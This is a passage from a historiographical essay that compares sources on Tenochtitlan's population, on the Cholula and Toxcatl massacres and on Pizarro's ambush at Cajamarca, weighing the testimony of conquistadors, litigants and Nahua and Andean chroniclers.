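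Gibson worked backwards from tribute records of the early 1560s, which implied a population of about 75,000. He rounded this up to 80,000, then assumed that three to five times as many people had lived there in 1519, which gave him 250,000 to 400,000. The result depends mostly on that multiplier, which is a guess about how many people had died or left in forty years.

Other scholars multiply the city's area by a likely density. At 12,000 people per square kilometre, Calnek's area of 12 square kilometres would have held 144,000. Jiménez Martínez measures only 9.44 square kilometres and allows 8,000 to 10,000 people in each, for a total of 75,000 to 95,000. He argues that the houses were low and that temples, markets and palaces took up much of the land. But by his own figures, Seville had about 14,500 people per square kilometre in 1500. At that density, his Tenochtitlan would have held about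 137,000.

Rojas defends higher totals for the city's population. He plotted its old districts on a modern map and measured their area at about 13.5 square kilometres. Calnek had found that ten to fifteen people often shared a house of 30 to 40 square metres, so Rojas calculates that homes for 200,000 people would have covered less than a tenth of the city. He adds that the city would have been no more crowded than Seville. His evidence shows only that the city had room for 200,000 people.

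Tenochtitlan was exceptionally large on all of these estimates except perhaps the lowest. *City Size in Late Postclassic Mesoamerica* (Smith 2005) reports a median area of 90 hectares for 87 cities in the region. Jiménez Martínez's estimate of Tenochtitlan's area is more than ten times that.

The city's population limits how many of its own men could have defended it. Fundación Yuste reports 60,000 warriors protecting 300,000 civilians. If 30 per cent of the inhabitants were men aged 15 to 52, a city of 75,000 had about 22,500 of them, one of 200,000 had 60,000, and one of 300,000 had 90,000. These are upper limits, since smallpox had struck a few months before the siege and some men must have been unfit to fight. Warriors from other towns could have made up part of any shortfall from the reported 60,000.

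The death toll also has to fit the city's population. Cortés's figures add up to more than 117,000 people killed, captured or dead of hunger and its effects, which is more than Jiménez Martínez's estimate of the entire population. Ixtlilxochitl's 240,000 dead exceeds Calnek's estimate too. Refugees and outside warriors could account for some of the excess, but many people also left alive after the surrender. A historian who prefers a small Tenochtitlan must therefore reject the largest tolls. Tens of thousands of deaths are plausible even for a small city, given the famine that both Cortés and the Nahua accounts describe. Even the largest of these tolls is on the scale of one city, unlike Las Casas's four million for Mexico.

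### The Spaniards' share of the attackers

Historians have much better figures for the Spaniards than for anyone else, because each man expected a share of the proceeds, but the counts still vary. *Introduction to the Aztec Economic World* says 600 men landed with Cortés in 1519. Cortés says he marched inland with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers, leaving about 150 men on the coast. Townsend estimates that about 500 Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan that November, while Cañizares-Esguerra, following Restall, gives 250. By the siege there were about 900, or 1,000 in round figures.

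A thousand Spaniards among 80,000 to 200,000 allies would have made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the besieging force. But the allied totals come from the same men who exaggerated the enemy. Cortés had some reason to play down the allies' role, but he also had reason to report large numbers of them, to show the king how many new vassals he had gained. Ixtlilxochitl wanted credit for Texcoco. Cortés's claim that more than 60,000 allies joined Gonzalo de Sandoval's 118 Spaniards on an expedition to Matalcingo is especially hard to believe, because the expedition came soon after a defeat that had led many allies to leave the siege.

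The table below uses 900 Spaniards and shows how the result changes with low and high counts of everyone else. The counts of defenders assume that every man of fighting age took part and that nobody came from outside.

| Assumption | Allies | Defenders | Spanish share of attackers | Attackers per defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few allies, large city | 24,000 | 90,000 | 3.6% | 0.3 |
| Few allies, small city | 24,000 | 22,500 | 3.6% | 1.1 |
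| Cortés's opening count, medium city | 75,000 | 60,000 | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| Many allies, large city | 200,000 | 90,000 | 0.4% | 2.2 |
| Many allies, small city | 200,000 | 22,500 | 0.4% | 8.9 |

Exaggeration affects the last two columns differently. If Cortés tripled the numbers of both allies and defenders, correcting them would barely change the odds between the two sides but would roughly triple the Spaniards' share of the attackers.

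Casualty figures offer a rough check on the Spanish share of the army. In the defeat before the Matalcingo expedition, Cortés reports 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies killed, so Spaniards made up at most about 4 per cent of the dead. Díaz's figures for the allies imply a similar share. The comparison is imprecise because the Mexica tried to capture Spaniards and nobody counted the allied dead carefully. Fundación Yuste puts the Spanish losses at about 60, which would raise the share slightly.

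The Spaniards were a small minority of the besiegers under every assumption in the table. They would have made up at least a tenth of the force only if they had at most 8,100 allies, a third of Díaz's low figure. Each Spaniard would have faced between 25 and 100 defenders without allies, but with them the attackers could have been anywhere from outnumbered nearly four to one to outnumbering the defenders almost nine to one. The surviving figures cannot show which side was larger, but they rule out a siege fought by only a few hundred men. Fundación Yuste gives Cortés about 100,000 indigenous allies but still concludes that he conquered an immense empire with "a handful of men".

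The few-against-many account is stronger for the battles against Tlaxcala in 1519. Cortés had indigenous allies even then. He took his horsemen, 100 foot soldiers, 400 men from Cempoala and 300 from Ixtacamaxtitlan on a dawn raid between the two largest battles. His whole force probably numbered little more than a thousand. If the Tlaxcalans had only a tenth of the 50,000 warriors Díaz remembered, they still outnumbered his force by nearly five to one. The Spaniards and their first allies held off a much larger army, but the fighting ended in an alliance and Tlaxcala kept its own rulers.

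## Who provoked the massacres at Cholula and Toxcatl

On 18 October 1519, Cortés's men and their Tlaxcalan allies killed thousands of people in Cholula, which had let them in six days earlier. It was Cortés's first great massacre, and the Tlaxcalans had been his allies for only a few weeks. In mid-May 1520, Pedro de Alvarado's men attacked the nobles and warriors dancing at the festival of Toxcatl in Tenochtitlan. Cortés and Alvarado both said they had struck first to prevent an attack. If so, a small force in serious danger was defending itself; otherwise, the Spaniards killed their hosts either to frighten everyone else or because somebody had misled them.

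### The accounts of Cholula

Cholula had a great temple of Quetzalcoatl that drew pilgrims from all over central Mexico. The archaeologist Geoffrey McCafferty, who compared the accounts of the massacre in Elementos (2016), puts the city's population at 30,000 to 50,000, with as many more in the surrounding area.

Most accounts agree on how the killing began. Cortés had the lords and a large number of other men gather in a courtyard, many of them summoned to carry his baggage. The Spaniards blocked the exits and attacked, and the Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans helped sack the city. The table compares the accounts on other points, using McCafferty's article and *Matanza de Cholula*, a comparison by the Mexican government archive Memórica.

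| Account | There? | Was there a plot? | Who revealed it | Who attacked | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1520 | Yes | Yes, with 50,000 Mexica warriors nearby | A local woman, through Malinche; then prisoners | Spaniards and allies | 3,000 |
| Vázquez de Tapia, 1529 | Yes | No | – | Spaniards, on Cortés's order | 4,500, or 20,000 in all |
| Andrés de Tapia, 1540s or earlier | Yes | Yes; the porters were disguised warriors | Warnings to Cortés | Spaniards and allies | No figure |
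| Gómara, 1552 | No | Yes | A local woman, through Malinche | Spaniards and allies | About 6,000 |
| Las Casas, 1552 | No | No | – | Spaniards | About 6,000 |
| Florentine Codex, 1550s–1570s | No | No | – | Spaniards, urged on by Tlaxcalans | No figure |
| Aguilar, about 1560 | Yes | None mentioned; the Cholulans stopped bringing supplies | – | Spaniards | 2,000 |
| Díaz, 1560s and after | Yes | Yes, with 20,000 Mexica warriors | Cempoalans, Tlaxcalans, priests and an old woman | Spaniards; he blames Tlaxcalans for the looting | No figure |
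| Muñoz Camargo, late 1500s | No | Yes, but revenge matters more | Tlaxcalans | Spaniards and Tlaxcalans | "Great multitudes" |
| Ixtlilxochitl, early 1600s | No | No | – | Spaniards | Over 5,000 |

A death toll of 2,000 to 6,000 would be between 4 and 20 per cent of the people in the city. Vázquez de Tapia's 20,000 would be at least 40 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Cortés's claim that the market soon filled again. But Cortés may have exaggerated, because he wanted the king to think he had restored order.

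The four Spanish writers who report a plot did not write independently. Gómara drew on Cortés, and Díaz drew on Gómara. Gómara and Andrés de Tapia also share whole passages, so one of them copied the other. The Nahua historian Chimalpahin repeats the story too, but only because he was copying Gómara's book and adding to it.

The two eyewitnesses who leave out the plot wrote for different purposes. Francisco de Aguilar was a friar by then and had no reward to seek. He says the captains pressed Cortés, against his opinion, to kill the men who brought wood and water, and that some Spaniards thought this wrong. He was writing forty years later, but he is unlikely to have forgotten an ambush by 50,000 warriors.

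Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a different man from Andrés, led the witnesses against Cortés when his residencia opened in 1529. Bautista y Lugo (2019) reports in *Morir de mala muerte* that the accusers said the Cholulans had received the Spaniards peacefully and fed them, and that the rumours of an ambush were false. Vázquez de Tapia added that nobody had warned him before Cortés gave the order, even though he was a captain. He was Cortés's enemy by then. In a petition about his own services, where he had no reason to make the campaign look criminal, he wrote that the Cholulans had supplied food very grudgingly.

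Cortés replied in 1534 with a huge questionnaire and 26 witnesses, all of whom supported the suspicion of an ambush. One was the friar Motolinía, who was not yet in Mexico in 1519. The court never passed sentence.

### The woman who warned Malinche

The best-known evidence for the plot is a warning that a woman of Cholula gave Malinche. The warning first appears in Cortés's letter of October 1520, a year after the massacre. He says that the woman told his interpreter to save herself by fleeing with her. In Gómara's version, Malinche passes the news to the other interpreter, Jerónimo de Aguilar, so that he can warn Cortés. In Díaz's later account, the woman is elderly, is married to a lord and wants Malinche as a wife for her son. Torquemada makes the woman a friend of Malinche.

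Díaz may have remembered details that Cortés left out. But every version of the story depends on a private conversation in Nahuatl between Malinche and a Cholulan woman. No Spaniard could have followed it, and nobody wrote down Malinche's own account. Neither the friar Aguilar nor the Nahua account in the Florentine Codex mentions the woman.

McCafferty suggests that Malinche may have arranged the massacre. She came from the Gulf coast, and he thinks she may have had kin in a Cholulan faction opposed to the city's rulers. He points out that the Lienzo de Tlaxcala shows her directing the attack, with Cortés absent, and that the Tlaxcalans wore headbands of plaited grass, *malinalli* in Nahuatl, which resembles her name. According to Muñoz Camargo, they wore the headbands so that the Spaniards could tell them from the Cholulans. The Lienzo also shows Malinche armed in other battles. McCafferty's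 theory is possible, but these clues are too slight to support it.

Díaz gives other evidence that more people could have checked. In the chapter translated in *Cholulans and Mexicas Plot to Defeat Spaniards* (Fitch 2004), three Cempoalans find street pits with sharpened stakes to kill the horses, and barricades and piles of stones on the roofs. Eight Tlaxcalans report that the Cholulans have sacrificed seven people, five of them children, and that families are leaving with their belongings. After receiving green stones and a promise of cloth, two priests say that half of Moctezuma's 20,000 warriors are already in the city.

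Cortés also reports preparations in the streets, and these are the strongest sign that the Cholulans expected a fight. But thousands of their Tlaxcalan enemies were camped outside, so they had good reason to prepare defences even if they planned no ambush. The Mexica army is much more doubtful. These accounts put its size at anywhere from 20,000 to 50,000, and none of them describes the Spaniards fighting it. McCafferty adds that, apart from the accounts of the massacre, there is no evidence that Cholula was ever an ally of the Mexica. Townsend nevertheless accepts in *Burying the White Gods* that Cholula mounted a concerted attack on Cortés, but she mentions it only in passing and doesn't argue for it.

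### What Cortés and the Tlaxcalans gained

Cortés had to explain to the king why he had killed people who had taken him in, and alleging a Cholulan plot let him call the massacre a punishment. The story was useful in Mexico too. In Díaz's account of Moctezuma's seizure, translated in Oregon State University's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico*, Cortés accuses Moctezuma of having sent troops to Cholula to destroy the Spaniards. But the story fits badly with Cortés's claim that Moctezuma gave him an empire, since it has Moctezuma trying to kill him only three weeks earlier. This makes it a little less likely that Cortés invented the whole thing.

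In 1529, Cortés's representative, García de Llerena, did not deny that Cortés had ordered the massacre at Cholula. In his defence of Cortés, which Sánchez-Godoy (2022) quotes in *Una obra de tiranos*, Llerena said Cortés wanted people to know how he had punished the Cholulans' treason, so that they would fear him from then on. Andrés de Tapia testified that the punishment was the main reason the Spaniards could continue their march without a war. Sánchez-Godoy thinks Vázquez de Tapia also justified the attack, but Bautista y Lugo and McCafferty both report the opposite.

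These admissions are better evidence of deliberate terror than anything in Las Casas, who was not there. Andrés de Tapia had described priests who let themselves burn in the temple while complaining that their god had not helped them. Las Casas has a similar scene but replaces the priests with a lord and his men, who ask what harm they have done to the Spaniards. Navarrete (2019), in *Cholula*, calls the massacre terrorism because the attackers gave no warning, chose places meant for peaceful activities and killed people who could not defend themselves.

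The Nahua writers of the Florentine Codex blamed the Tlaxcalans. In the translation in *Mexica Account of Cholula Massacre* (Fitch, 2004), the Tlaxcalans hate the Cholulans and tell the Spaniards that the Cholulans are evil and friends of the Mexica. The Cholulans then come to the courtyard without swords or shields. This chapter is in the less reliable opening part of Book Twelve. Its writers came from the Valley of Mexico and had their own quarrel with Tlaxcala. They were also working for a Spanish friar, so accusing Tlaxcalans was safer than accusing Spaniards.

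Muñoz Camargo, who wrote on Tlaxcala's behalf, partly agrees with them. In his account, as given in Fitch's *What Happened in Cholula* (2004), the Tlaxcalans send an envoy named Patlahuatzin to urge the Cholulans to make peace with the Spaniards. The Cholulans flay his face and forearms and send him home to die. The Tlaxcalans ask Cortés for vengeance, and he promises it. Neither Cortés nor Díaz mentions the envoy. In *Los españoles se ponen en marcha*, a chapter of *Visión de los vencidos*, León-Portilla suspects that the Tlaxcalans may have made him up to excuse their part in the massacre. Even so, writers from two hostile peoples agree that Tlaxcala wanted the attack, which is more convincing than either account alone.

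The Tlaxcalans may not have tricked Cortés. They had warned him against going to Cholula, and Moctezuma's envoys had proposed it. Once he was there, the Tlaxcalans had a chance to attack an enemy, take plunder and put friendlier men in power. Torquemada says that only three of Cholula's six districts sided with the Mexica. After the massacre Cortés dealt with lords of another faction, and Cholulan warriors later joined his assault on Tenochtitlan.

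The best-supported explanation for the Cholula massacre is that Cortés wanted to spread terror. He admitted this in his own defence, and most of the people in the courtyard could not fight back. He may also have feared an ambush, and the Tlaxcalans probably encouraged that fear, but he chose to call people together and then kill them.

### The burials at San Gabriel

In 1972 archaeologists dug up 671 skeletons in the yard of Cholula's convent of San Gabriel, near where the temple of Quetzalcoatl probably stood. McCafferty believes that many of them were victims of the massacre. Some had lost their heads or limbs, and some bones had cuts from a sharp tool such as a sword. Infants and young people made up about 45 per cent of the total. If these people died in October 1519, the Cholulans had not sent all their families away before the supposed ambush, and the attackers did not spare the children,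 although several Spanish authors say they did.

In *¿Matanza o…?*, Gándara Vázquez recalls working as a student on the dig. Its director, Roberto García Moll, was preparing to announce at a conference that he had found the victims of the 1519 massacre at Cholula. Then Gándara Vázquez uncovered two coins beside one of the skeletons. After they were cleaned, García Moll told the team that at least one came from a mint in New Spain. No such mint existed until years after the massacre, so the burial had to be later. The dead also lay on their backs in the Christian manner, some of them in family groups. The team decided that they had more probably died in an epidemic between 1545 and 1548.

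Historians can't yet use the children's skeletons as evidence about 1519. McCafferty cites a report that one coin bore the date 1512, but that doesn't help if the other was later. The excavators published no photographs of the cleaned coins and no exact dates for them. They also thought the site might contain two groups of burials, one from the massacre and one from an epidemic. Someone would first have to find the coins, date more of the graves and examine the cut bones again.

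Even skeletons that certainly came from the massacre could not show what the lords of Cholula had been planning. A statement one of Cortés's men made before Cortés wrote his letter would be more useful, as would an account by a surviving Cholulan lord.

### Alvarado's attack at Toxcatl

Cortés and Díaz were away fighting Narváez when Alvarado attacked the dancers, so Díaz could only repeat what Alvarado told Cortés afterwards, that a priest, two nobles and other Mexica had revealed a plan to free Moctezuma and kill the Spaniards. According to Díaz, Cortés answered angrily that the attack was a very bad deed and a great blunder, and that Alvarado's explanation was hardly true.

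The best Spanish evidence comes from lawsuits. Olivier (2020), in *Pedro de Alvarado y la Matanza de Tóxcatl*, compares the testimony of three men who were in the city, including Alvarado. According to the introduction to a facsimile by the Mexican historical institute INEHRM (2019), an archivist found the file of Alvarado's residencia in a bundle labelled "useless papers" and published it in 1847.

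Alvarado testified in 1529 that he had seen the Mexica preparing sacrifices in front of an image of Huitzilopochtli. He took aside one of the intended victims, who told him that the Mexica meant to put the image back on top of the main temple and throw out the Spaniards' statue of the Virgin, and that warriors had already gathered to kill Alvarado. Another informant, Hernando de Tezcoco, said that the Spaniards' prisoners had hidden weapons and that Moctezuma kept a golden club under his bed. Moctezuma refused to stop the ceremony, so Alvarado went to the temple, where he says the Mexica wounded him and killed a Spaniard.

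Vázquez de Tapia, who had stayed in the city with Alvarado, contradicted him in the same proceedings. He said Alvarado had seized three men beside the images and tortured them. One died without revealing anything, and the other two "said what he wanted". The Spaniards then killed the dancers and some lords who were with Moctezuma. When Alvarado came back wounded and complained, Moctezuma replied that his people would have done nothing if Alvarado had not started it. Vázquez de Tapia blamed greed and cruelty. He had heard Alvarado call Moctezuma a dog who no longer gave him anything, and then start saying that the Indians were about to rebel.

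A soldier named Juan Álvarez had told much the same story in 1521, in a case that Velázquez brought against Cortés. In his version, Alvarado tortured two men who were impersonating gods. The men said they were going to be sacrificed and were glad of it, and that the Mexica would attack after the festival. Álvarez also heard Alvarado say, on his way back from the temple, that the Spaniards had struck first because the Mexica were going to attack them. Alvarado boasted of two or three thousand dead and added that between two rogues the one who attacks first wins. His admission that the Spaniards struck first contradicts his later claim that the Mexica had attacked him at the temple.

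Álvarez and Vázquez de Tapia both testified for men who wanted to ruin Cortés or Alvarado. But they testified eight years apart in different cases and agree about the torture. Álvarez also included the prisoners' warning of an attack, which helped Alvarado's defence, so he was not just saying whatever would do the most damage.

Vázquez de Tapia put the dead at about four hundred, which is more believable than Alvarado's boast, because an accuser had no reason to choose a low figure. Las Casas wrote of more than two thousand young nobles and said the Spaniards attacked in several parts of the city at once. No printed work had mentioned the massacre when Las Casas finished his book in 1542. Sánchez-Godoy suggests that he heard about it in Guatemala from Alonso de Maldonado, the judge who had conducted a later residencia of Alvarado there.

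Cortés does not mention the Toxcatl massacre in his letters. His defence in 1529 also left it out, although the court was asking whether he had failed to punish men who harmed the population. His representative praised Alvarado and blamed the uprising on messages Narváez sent to Moctezuma. Cortés gave the same explanation in his questions of 1534, and three of his witnesses confirmed it without mentioning the dancers. He had openly defended the killings at Cholula as punishment for a plot, so he would probably have said so if he had believed that Alvarado had discovered another.

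### What the Mexica could know about it

The Nahuatl account in Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex describes the attack as seen from inside the courtyard. The Spaniards close the gates, cut off the drummers' hands and heads, and stab and lance everyone they can reach. León-Portilla's introduction to *La matanza del Templo Mayor en la fiesta de Tóxcatl* lists other indigenous texts, including the Codex Aubin, that say Alvarado prepared the massacre. Many people in the city must have known survivors, so these texts are good evidence of what happened to the dancers. But the indigenous writers could not have known what Alvarado had heard from his prisoners.

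Olivier thinks it quite plausible that the Mexica really were planning to attack the Spaniards. The Mexica were experienced warriors, and the Spaniards had just divided their forces. Toxcatl honoured the gods of war and acted out the death and rebirth of the king, which made it an ideal occasion to free Moctezuma and sacrifice his captors. Olivier also finds it demeaning to picture the Mexica as helpless victims who would never have thought of resisting.

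His argument shows that the Mexica had a motive and an opportunity, but it is weak evidence of a plan. They held the festival every year, and Vázquez de Tapia says they had asked Cortés for permission before he left. In the extract printed in the American Historical Association's *López de Gómara on Mexica Rebellion*, they also ask Alvarado, to avoid suspicion, but innocent people would have asked too. The only direct evidence of a plan comes from Alvarado and from prisoners he had probably tortured. Those prisoners had been chosen to die as gods and were unlikely to know much about military plans.

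Ixtlilxochitl blamed the Tlaxcalans, saying they had invented the plot and reported it to Alvarado. They hated the Mexica, but Ixtlilxochitl wrote almost a century later, and the informants in the trial testimony are mostly Alvarado's prisoners. Las Casas thought the Spaniards wanted to spread terror, as they had at Cholula. Alvarado may have hoped for that effect, but his side never claimed it, and what he said to Álvarez sounds more like a frightened man's excuse for attacking first. The evidence suggests that he expected an attack, forced prisoners to confirm it, and killed the dancers before anyone could test the prisoners' statements.

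Notes from the interrogations, or statements his men made before Cortés returned in June 1520, could show whether Alvarado had any better reason to expect an attack. For the Mexica side, historians would need an account by someone who helped organise the festival, but Alvarado's men killed many of the nobles who could have given one.

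## Cajamarca and the conquest of Peru in Spanish and Andean accounts

Pizarro's men defended their actions at Cajamarca much as Cortés and Alvarado had defended their massacres. On 16 November 1532 the Spaniards at Cajamarca spent the day hidden in the buildings around the town square. When Atahualpa arrived late in the afternoon, they rushed out, seized him and killed thousands of his people. No allied army fought beside them, so Cajamarca is the best evidence from either conquest that a very small force could do something decisive alone.

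The main events are well established. Atahualpa came at Pizarro's invitation, and the Dominican friar Vicente de Valverde went out with an interpreter and a religious book to speak to him. The Spaniards then attacked from positions they had prepared and captured Atahualpa without losing anyone. Participants who disliked one another agree on this, and Andean authors dispute the friar's part much more than the ambush itself.

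### The men who were there

Hernando Pizarro, the governor's brother, gave his account in a letter to the judges of Santo Domingo in 1533. Two accounts by other participants appeared in Seville in 1534. The first was anonymous, but the Peruvian historian Raúl Porras Barrenechea attributed it to a captain, Cristóbal de Mena. The second was by Xerez, Francisco Pizarro's secretary. Miguel de Estete, a horseman and clerk, wrote in about 1535, and Juan Ruiz de Arce, another horseman, told the story to his heirs in about 1545. Diego de Trujillo, a foot soldier, dictated his memories in 1571 at the viceroy's request. Oesterreicher (1997) compares these texts in *Cajamarca 1532* and thinks Trujillo's has the shape of a story he had told many times.

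Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the governor, also finished an account in 1571. Oesterreicher counts him as an eyewitness and says he was seventeen in 1532. But he is not on the list of men who shared Atahualpa's ransom, the main record of who was at Cajamarca. He may have been too junior for a share, or may have stayed on the coast.

Pedro Pizarro is the source for the famous detail that many Spaniards wet themselves from terror on the night before the ambush. According to the introduction to a scholarly edition of his *Relación del descubrimiento y conquista de los Reinos del Piru*, as many as eight earlier printings had followed a spurious copy, so what he claimed to have seen himself needs checking. Mena's account is separate evidence that the men were afraid. He wrote that everyone, great or small, patrolled with his weapons that night, and that the men had accepted food from the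 Incas but not eaten it, in case it was poisoned.

### What Atahualpa's men carried

Hernando Pizarro says that Atahualpa left his armed men behind and brought five or six thousand others, who had only small darts and slings under their shirts. Xerez also mentions hidden slings and bags of stones, and takes them as a sign of "a treacherous design". Yet he writes that no Indian raised a weapon against a Spaniard throughout the attack. A manuscript that Markham quotes in his notes to Xerez describes a thousand men with fire-hardened pikes, followed by a squadron with hammers of copper and silver.

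A sling was a serious weapon, and Xerez says that slingers formed the front rank of Inca armies. It was little use in a packed square, however, because a man needed room and warning to use it. Hernando had good reason to make the enemy sound dangerous, but he explained the easy victory by saying that "the Indians were unarmed". Covey accepts that some of the retinue had slings, but notes that the experienced soldiers at the core of Atahualpa's army were not among them. Many of these soldiers were still in camp, waiting to join the procession.

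The size of that army is much less certain. Xerez estimated more than thirty thousand men in the camp, and a coastal chief had told Pizarro fifty thousand. According to Mena, the captains who visited the camp spoke of eighty thousand but told their companions forty thousand to avoid discouraging them. Diamond's two figures for the army match Mena's. The ratio of almost five hundred to one therefore relies on the estimate of a frightened man who had seen the camp for one evening. Most of the people in the camp never entered the square.

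### What Atahualpa intended

Before reaching Cajamarca, the Spaniards tortured people to find out whether Atahualpa meant to fight. In Xerez's account, one man said that Atahualpa had posted troops at the foot of the mountains, on the summit and at Cajamarca. Hernando reports a similar confession. The Spaniards then climbed the pass and found it undefended. Hernando admitted that a force there could easily have stopped them, because the horses could not leave the road. Markham noticed that Hernando mentions using torture on three occasions in his letter, and that the victims lied each time.

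Hernando also says that on the morning of the ambush, Atahualpa's messengers told some Indian girls who served the Spaniards to run away, because Atahualpa was coming that afternoon to kill the Christians. His story closely resembles that of the woman who warned Malinche at Cholula. In both, the evidence of a plot is a private conversation that the Spaniards could not have followed for themselves.

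Atahualpa's captors recorded conflicting explanations from him. In Mena's account, he says he had intended to seize Pizarro but was seized himself. In Xerez's, he says that he had wanted to come in peace, but that his captains had prevented him and were now dead. He was speaking through an interpreter, and as a prisoner he had good reason to blame the dead captains.

Atahualpa probably meant to bring the Spaniards under his control eventually, since they had plundered his storehouses and mistreated local lords. But he had let them through a pass he could have closed, and he came to the meeting with singers, sweepers and nobles in litters. He seems to have thought that 168 men in the middle of his empire were in no position to attack him.

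### The friar's book

| Author | What Atahualpa does with the book | What the friar does next |
|---|---|---|
| Hernando Pizarro, 1533 | Asks for it and throws it on the ground | Tells the governor there is no time to lose |
| Mena, 1534 | Throws it among his people; the friar had thought he wanted to kiss it | Shouts to the Christians to come out against "these enemy dogs" |
| Xerez, 1534 | Cannot open it at first, strikes the friar's arm, opens it himself and throws it five or six paces | Reports what has happened |
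| Estete, about 1535 | Admires the writing more than what it says, then throws it | Tells the governor to attack and absolves him |
| Ruiz de Arce, about 1545 | Tosses it aside, mocking the friar | Comes back weeping and calling on God |
| Trujillo, 1571 | Hurls it like an iron quoit | Says Atahualpa has become a Lucifer |

These men agree that Atahualpa threw the book, but they were watching from doorways and could have heard little. The interpreter told them some of it later. Pedro Cataño, a soldier whose testimony Oesterreicher quotes, reported what Atahualpa said to his nobles "as the interpreter afterwards made public". The sources disagree on the interpreter's name, which is Martinillo in Markham's notes and Felipillo according to the chronicler Pedro Cieza de León.

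In nearly every version of the conversation, Atahualpa refuses to move until the Spaniards return what they have stolen. This demand is more believable than the rest of the conversation because it reflects badly on the Spaniards, who had no need to invent it. In Xerez's version, Atahualpa says he knows how they have treated his chiefs and taken cloth from his storehouses, and the friar blames some Indians for the theft. Porras Barrenechea interpreted the demand as an ultimatum. Oesterreicher objects that this reading makes Atahualpa responsible for his own capture, although the Spaniards had already planned it.

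Oesterreicher argues that Valverde was delivering the *requerimiento*, the legal demand for submission, and that the exchange only looked like a dialogue because the pauses for translation let Atahualpa reply. Gómara's version fits this reading best. His friar begins with Adam, goes on to Christ, Saint Peter and the popes, says that a pope has granted these lands to the king of Spain, and threatens war if Atahualpa refuses to obey. Atahualpa answers that the pope is giving away what belongs to someone else.

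Valverde may well have said something of the kind. Covey explains that Pizarro's contract obliged him to approach native rulers peacefully and tell them about Spain's Catholic mission, and that Valverde was the only churchman left on the expedition. The others had died or gone back to Panama to protest at Pizarro's leadership. But Gómara was not there, and he knew what a friar was supposed to say on such an occasion. None of the participants in the table calls the speech by its legal name, so Gómara's closely matching version may be only a good guess.

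Later authors continued to embellish the scene. Gómara has Atahualpa leaf through the book and remark that it tells him nothing. *El desencuentro en Cajamarca* (Ortega, 2018) gives a version in which Atahualpa holds the book to his ear and hears no voice. The participants in the table do not mention him holding it to his ear. Xerez stresses instead that Atahualpa, unlike other Indians, showed no astonishment at the letters and paper.

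### Who gave the signal

Hernando Pizarro says he had arranged for the captain of artillery to fire at his signal and for everyone to come out at the sound. In his account, the guns fire before Francisco seizes Atahualpa. In Xerez's account, Francisco walks into the crowd with only four men able to keep up, takes Atahualpa by the arm and shouts "Santiago", and the guns fire only after that. Xerez was Francisco's secretary and makes a hero of him, while Hernando gives himself a larger part. Trujillo, who says he was one of 24 men with Francisco, supports Xerez, because in his account the horsemen appear when the foot soldiers are already pulling Atahualpa from his litter.

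Whatever the order of events, the thrown book did not cause the attack. Xerez himself writes that Pizarro had already picked twenty men to take Atahualpa alive, aimed the guns and told the cavalry to wait for them to fire. Mena treats the insult to Scripture as the decisive moment, but his companions had set the trap hours before.

The two accounts also differ over Francisco's injured hand. Xerez says Francisco was slightly wounded while protecting Atahualpa, and Hernando adds that the knife belonged to a Christian.

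### How many died

Xerez counts two thousand dead in the square and on the plain, and more than three thousand prisoners. Mena puts the dead at six or seven thousand and says many others lost an arm. Ruiz de Arce gives seven thousand and says the figure came from Atahualpa. Hernando Pizarro gives no number.

If Hernando was right that Atahualpa brought only five or six thousand people, seven thousand cannot have died unless the horsemen also killed many of those waiting outside the town. Xerez's dead and prisoners add up to about five thousand, which fits Hernando's estimate better. Hernando and Xerez also disagree with Ruiz de Arce about the time available. Xerez says the fighting began after sunset and lasted half an hour, while Ruiz de Arce remembered that two hours of daylight remained and the killing lasted two hours.

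Two thousand deaths would average about twelve for each of the 168 men, and seven thousand about forty-two. But Ruiz de Arce describes people climbing over one another in heaps until they suffocated, and a crowd pushing down a stretch of the wall up to thirty paces wide. A toll in the low thousands is the safest estimate, and panic in an enclosed space must have caused some of the deaths.

### The secretary's version

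Xerez wrote on Pizarro's orders. He had broken a leg in the fighting and had time to work while it healed. According to Guarnieri Calò Carducci's *Imágenes de la conquista* (2015), he received 8,880 pesos of gold and 362 marks of silver from the ransom. He called his book a "true account" because he was correcting one published in Seville a few months earlier. He used the same printer and the same woodcut of the friar with Atahualpa, but added the arms of the pope and the emperor.

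The book he was correcting was less tidy. Mena, who wrote it, was a friend of Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner and later enemy, and thought Pizarro had cheated him. He complained that merchants who arrived with Almagro got two or three golden cups each, while many of the men who had won the treasure, including him, received less than they deserved. His grudge makes him an unreliable judge of Pizarro, but it also left him free to describe fear, torture and looting.

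Mena's account soon became little known in Spain and survived mainly in Italian. Oviedo copied Xerez's account into his history of the Indies, and historians drew on it for centuries. Oviedo's description of the blow to the friar's arm, which uses the same words as Xerez's, is therefore not independent evidence of the blow.

The official version had to explain why Pizarro had attacked Atahualpa, who was visiting him. Xerez has Pizarro tell the captive that the Spaniards seized him because he came with a great army after promising peace, and because he had thrown down the book of God's words. Soon the official version also had to explain why Pizarro had killed Atahualpa after taking the ransom. Xerez, like Sancho, justified the killing by citing a secret army. In his account, a local chief warns Pizarro that two hundred thousand warriors and thirty thousand cannibals are on their way from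 Quito.

Earlier reports of this kind should have made the Spaniards cautious. Tortured men had said there was an army near Huamachuco, but Hernando rode out to look for it and found nothing. Xerez wrote of such rumours that the Indians "said many things which were not true". Mena gave the charge some support. He reported that Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima confessed to marching on the Spaniards three or four times and turning back each time on Atahualpa's orders, but Chalcuchima said this under torture. Mena linked the execution to the Spaniards' fear that they would all die, and did not repeat the formal charges when he described it.

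Spaniards criticised the killing almost at once. Guarnieri Calò Carducci cites a letter to the king from Gaspar de Espinosa, the governor of Panama, who had helped to finance Pizarro's first expeditions. Espinosa wrote that Pizarro had executed Atahualpa on a mere suspicion, which someone should have checked, and that he could have sent him elsewhere, perhaps to Panama. Espinosa was also hinting that he would have governed Peru better. Still, he was not convinced by the conquerors' account, even though few people in Panama had heard any other.

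### Four versions from the Andes

No Andean account of Cajamarca dates from the 1530s, and the four best-known ones are not by eyewitnesses. Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard who worked as a Quechua interpreter, wrote the one closest to Atahualpa's family. His wife, Angelina Yupanqui, was an Inca noblewoman. Her family had given her to Atahualpa when she was a girl, and she later had two sons with Francisco Pizarro. Betanzos relied heavily on her relatives for his *Suma y narración de los Incas*, which he finished for the viceroy in 1557. Historians had only its opening chapters until the full text appeared in 1987.

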